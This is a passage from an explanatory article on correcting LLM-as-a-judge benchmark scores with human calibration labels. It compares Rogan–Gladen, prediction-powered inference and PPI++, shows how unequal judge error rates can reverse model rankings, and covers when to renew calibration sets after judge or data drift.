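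*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also gives a rule for dividing the human labels between met and unmet items. For the judge that reports 42%, the rule assigns about 141 of 200 labels to unmet items, which reduces the margin from 12 points with an even split to 10. As before, a tester who uses the judge's verdicts to find the extra unmet items has to weight them.

The correction can give impossible results when there are very few unmet items. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to film recommendations with only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

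### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, skips sensitivity and specificity. It measures the judge's average error on the human-graded items and subtracts it from the judge's average on the whole benchmark:

θ = judge's pass rate on the benchmark − (judge's pass rate − human pass rate on the calibration set)

Suppose people grade 200 randomly chosen items from the 80% example. They pass 150 and the judge passes 158, so the judge's pass rate is 4 percentage points too high and the corrected score is 76%.

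A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts a weight *λ* that depends on how informative they are:

θ = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the benchmark − judge's pass rate on the calibration set)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge. In the example, the best value of *λ* is about 0.7.

The table compares the methods in this example, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and 5,000 other judge verdicts.

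| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.7 points |
| PPI++ | 4.3 points |

Rogan–Gladen often does worse than ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels, as it does here. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the formula can beat human labels alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none was good enough.

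Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using human labels for 10% of the pairs (fewer than 50). The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. Those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, so they barely narrow down a score between 0 and 100.

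Unlike prediction-powered inference, Rogan–Gladen still works when the assistant's true pass rate differs from the one in the calibration set. Suppose the calibration conversations come from an assistant that meets 60% of its items, and the judge gives it 66%. A new assistant meets 20%, and the judge gives it 42%. Subtracting the old 6-point error, as prediction-powered inference would, gives 36%, which is far too high. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 20% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are still 90% and 70%. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs human labels for every assistant, while Rogan–Gladen can reuse old ones as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

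### How many human labels a judge can save

The most that an unbiased correction can gain from a judge depends on phi, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that, however many verdicts the judge gives, each human label is worth at most this many:

1 / (1 − phi²)

They also prove that this number is at most 2 if the judge is right no more often than the assistant succeeds. That limit matters most when an older model judges a newer, better one. In their experiments, which used models that are now obsolete, the number exceeded 2 only when strong judges graded a much weaker model.

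Hidden requirements may be an exception, since recognizing a question about the budget is easier than thinking to ask it. But the judge still has to be accurate. When an assistant meets 20% of its items, a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity makes each human label worth up to 3.7 labels used without a judge. With 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, each label is worth at most 1.3, so a tester with 200 human labels gains at most about as much from the judge as from 60 more labels.

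### Comparing two assistants

If a judge has the same error rates for every assistant, the raw scores rank the assistants correctly but understate the gaps between them. Collot and colleagues show that each measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by *J*. With a *J* of 0.6, a true gap of 40 points appears as 24.

Uncorrected scores can rank assistants in the wrong order when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose assistant A truly meets 60% of its items and assistant B meets 55%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B, perhaps because B fails by giving long lists of plausible tips. The table shows the scores before and after correction.

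| | A | B | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 60% | 55% | A by 5 points |
| Raw score | 65% | 70% | B by 5 points |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 67% | B by 7 points |
| Both corrected with B's error rates | 45% | 55% | B by 10 points |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 55% | A by 5 points |

Correcting both assistants' scores with the same error rates divides the raw difference between them by *J*. This never changes which assistant is ahead, but it always enlarges the gap, so if the raw ranking is wrong, the correction makes it look more convincing.

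A judge's error rates might differ between assistants because it favours models from its own family or because one assistant's failures are subtler. They can differ even if the judge treats every assistant alike. Under an all-or-nothing rule like iPrefBench's, the judge from the first section wrongly passes about 20% of five-item tasks with one unmet item, but only 0.2% of those with all five unmet (if its errors are independent). A strong assistant's failed tasks tend to have fewer unmet items, so the judge wrongly passes a larger share of them. The tester should therefore measure error rates separately for each assistant, and for whole tasks if the benchmark scores whole tasks.

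Measuring the difference between assistants A and B to within 5 points takes nearly 400 independent human labels per assistant with PPI++ and unlimited judge verdicts, or about 750 without the judge. Having people grade both assistants on the same scenarios can reduce these numbers, because some scenarios are hard for both.

### A correction that made the wrong model look better

Fiedler (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026) found a severe case of this problem on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and explained their reasoning. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The questions have an answer key, so the true scores were known.

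A third of the questions served as the calibration set. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only the labels for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a new one that nobody had graded. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead on the biology questions in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
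| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Gemma 3 was better than Qwen, but the raw verdicts scored it well below Qwen, and the shared correction widened the gap. Both judges rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and only 1% to 3% of Qwen's. The shared correction assumed that the judges rarely rejected correct answers from either model, so it treated Gemma 3's rejected answers as wrong. With Mistral Large as the judge, it lowered Gemma 3's score from 70% to 24%, although the true score was 77%. Self-preference does not explain the difference in rejection rates, since the Gemma judge also rejected far more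 correct answers from Gemma 3 than from Qwen.

Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the intervals were too wide to be useful, even with twice as many labels. PPI++ used the same number of labels as the shared correction and correctly identified which model was ahead, but it overstated the lead. Both judges were so inaccurate on Gemma 3's answers that PPI++ had to rely mostly on the human-labelled questions. The overstatement may be due to which third of the questions had human labels.

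### Two checks before sharing error rates

Fiedler proposes two checks that would have given a warning here. The first is to calculate *J* separately for each assistant. In biology, Mistral Large's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, barely better than guessing. The second is to calculate the difference in *J* between the assistants, with its confidence interval. The difference was 0.29 for Mistral Large and 0.35 for Gemma 4, and both intervals were far from zero.

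In simulations with a true difference of 5 points between two models, Fiedler set the judge's *J* to 0.3 for one model and gradually raised it for the other. By the time the gap in *J* reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels stayed reliable throughout.

A shared correction can mislead even when it passes both checks. On the mathematics questions, the true scores of Gemma 3 and Qwen differed by only 0.3 points. *J* was moderate for both models, and the intervals for the difference in *J* between them included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

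Comparing only *J* can also miss differences in sensitivity and specificity that cancel out. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 on one assistant, and 0.85 and 0.80 on another, has a *J* of 0.65 on both. If both assistants meet half their items, the first scores 62.5% and the second 52.5%, and applying the same correction to both widens this false gap from 10 points to about 15. It is therefore better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately. In the mathematics test, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 6 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, with an interval from 2 to 10 points, so this comparison would have revealed the difference.

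These checks need human labels for every assistant's dialogues, so sharing saves less labeling work. With 50 met and 50 unmet items per assistant, the gap of 0.20 in *J* between assistants A and B would have a margin of error of almost 0.20, and a tester would detect it only about half the time. Finding no gap in a sample of that size is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Fiedler recommends PPI++ with separate labels when the judge is reasonably good on both assistants. If the checks look bad, the tester should make a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result. When publishing the results, the tester should state whether the scores are corrected, whether the assistants share a calibration set, how large it is and what the confidence intervals cover. The tester should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each assistant.

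*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to rank a new model that nobody has graded. The method learns from older models' pairwise comparisons how features such as length and formatting sway each judge, then adjusts the new model's results to account for them. It was more accurate than competing methods on Chatbot Arena. But it assumes these features sway the judge in the same way for the new model, and it can't correct for anything the features don't capture.

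### When to renew a calibration set

Some changes only require running the judge again on conversations that people have already graded. Others require new human labels.

| What changed | What the tester needs to do |
|---|---|
| Judge version or prompt | Run the new judge on the old calibration conversations |
| Wording of a checklist item | Have people regrade that item, then run the judge |
| Assistant | Have people grade a sample of the new assistant's conversations |
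| Type of conversation, including a new simulated user | Have people grade a sample of the new conversations |

**New judge version.** Even a small update to a judge model can change its scores a lot. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals. Each update replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. Newer versions were not consistently stricter. Adjusting all the scores by one formula corrected the average but hardly any of the changes in ranking.

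They suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before using it. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the tester shouldn't use it. If it changes the order, the tester should regrade everything, and if only the average moves, recalibrating is enough. These judges gave graded scores, so the figures don't carry over to yes/no items. A benchmark that switches judges should still regrade its older assistants' conversations.

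A provider can also change a model without announcing it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, detects such changes by regularly giving the judge the same human-graded examples. Since the examples and their labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the results must come from the judge. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result is a poor substitute because it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

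**New type of conversation.** *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a fixed judge comes to agree less with people when users behave differently or new kinds of cases appear. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the same judge was wrong about 2% of film recommendations, 8% of those from Yelp and 22% of those from Amazon. A calibration set of laptop conversations may therefore be a poor guide to how well the judge grades conversations about making friends at university.

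Fixed examples can't reveal this kind of change, so the tester has to keep grading new conversations. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company system in which people regrade about 300 items a week. The sample favours newer products, where the judge is most likely to go wrong. At least three people grade each item, and the developers compare how often the judge and each person agree with the majority. If the judge has drifted, they revise its scoring guide and keep the old one in case the revision makes things worse. They would have to weight the sample before using it to correct a score, because it contains a larger share of new products than the system normally handles.
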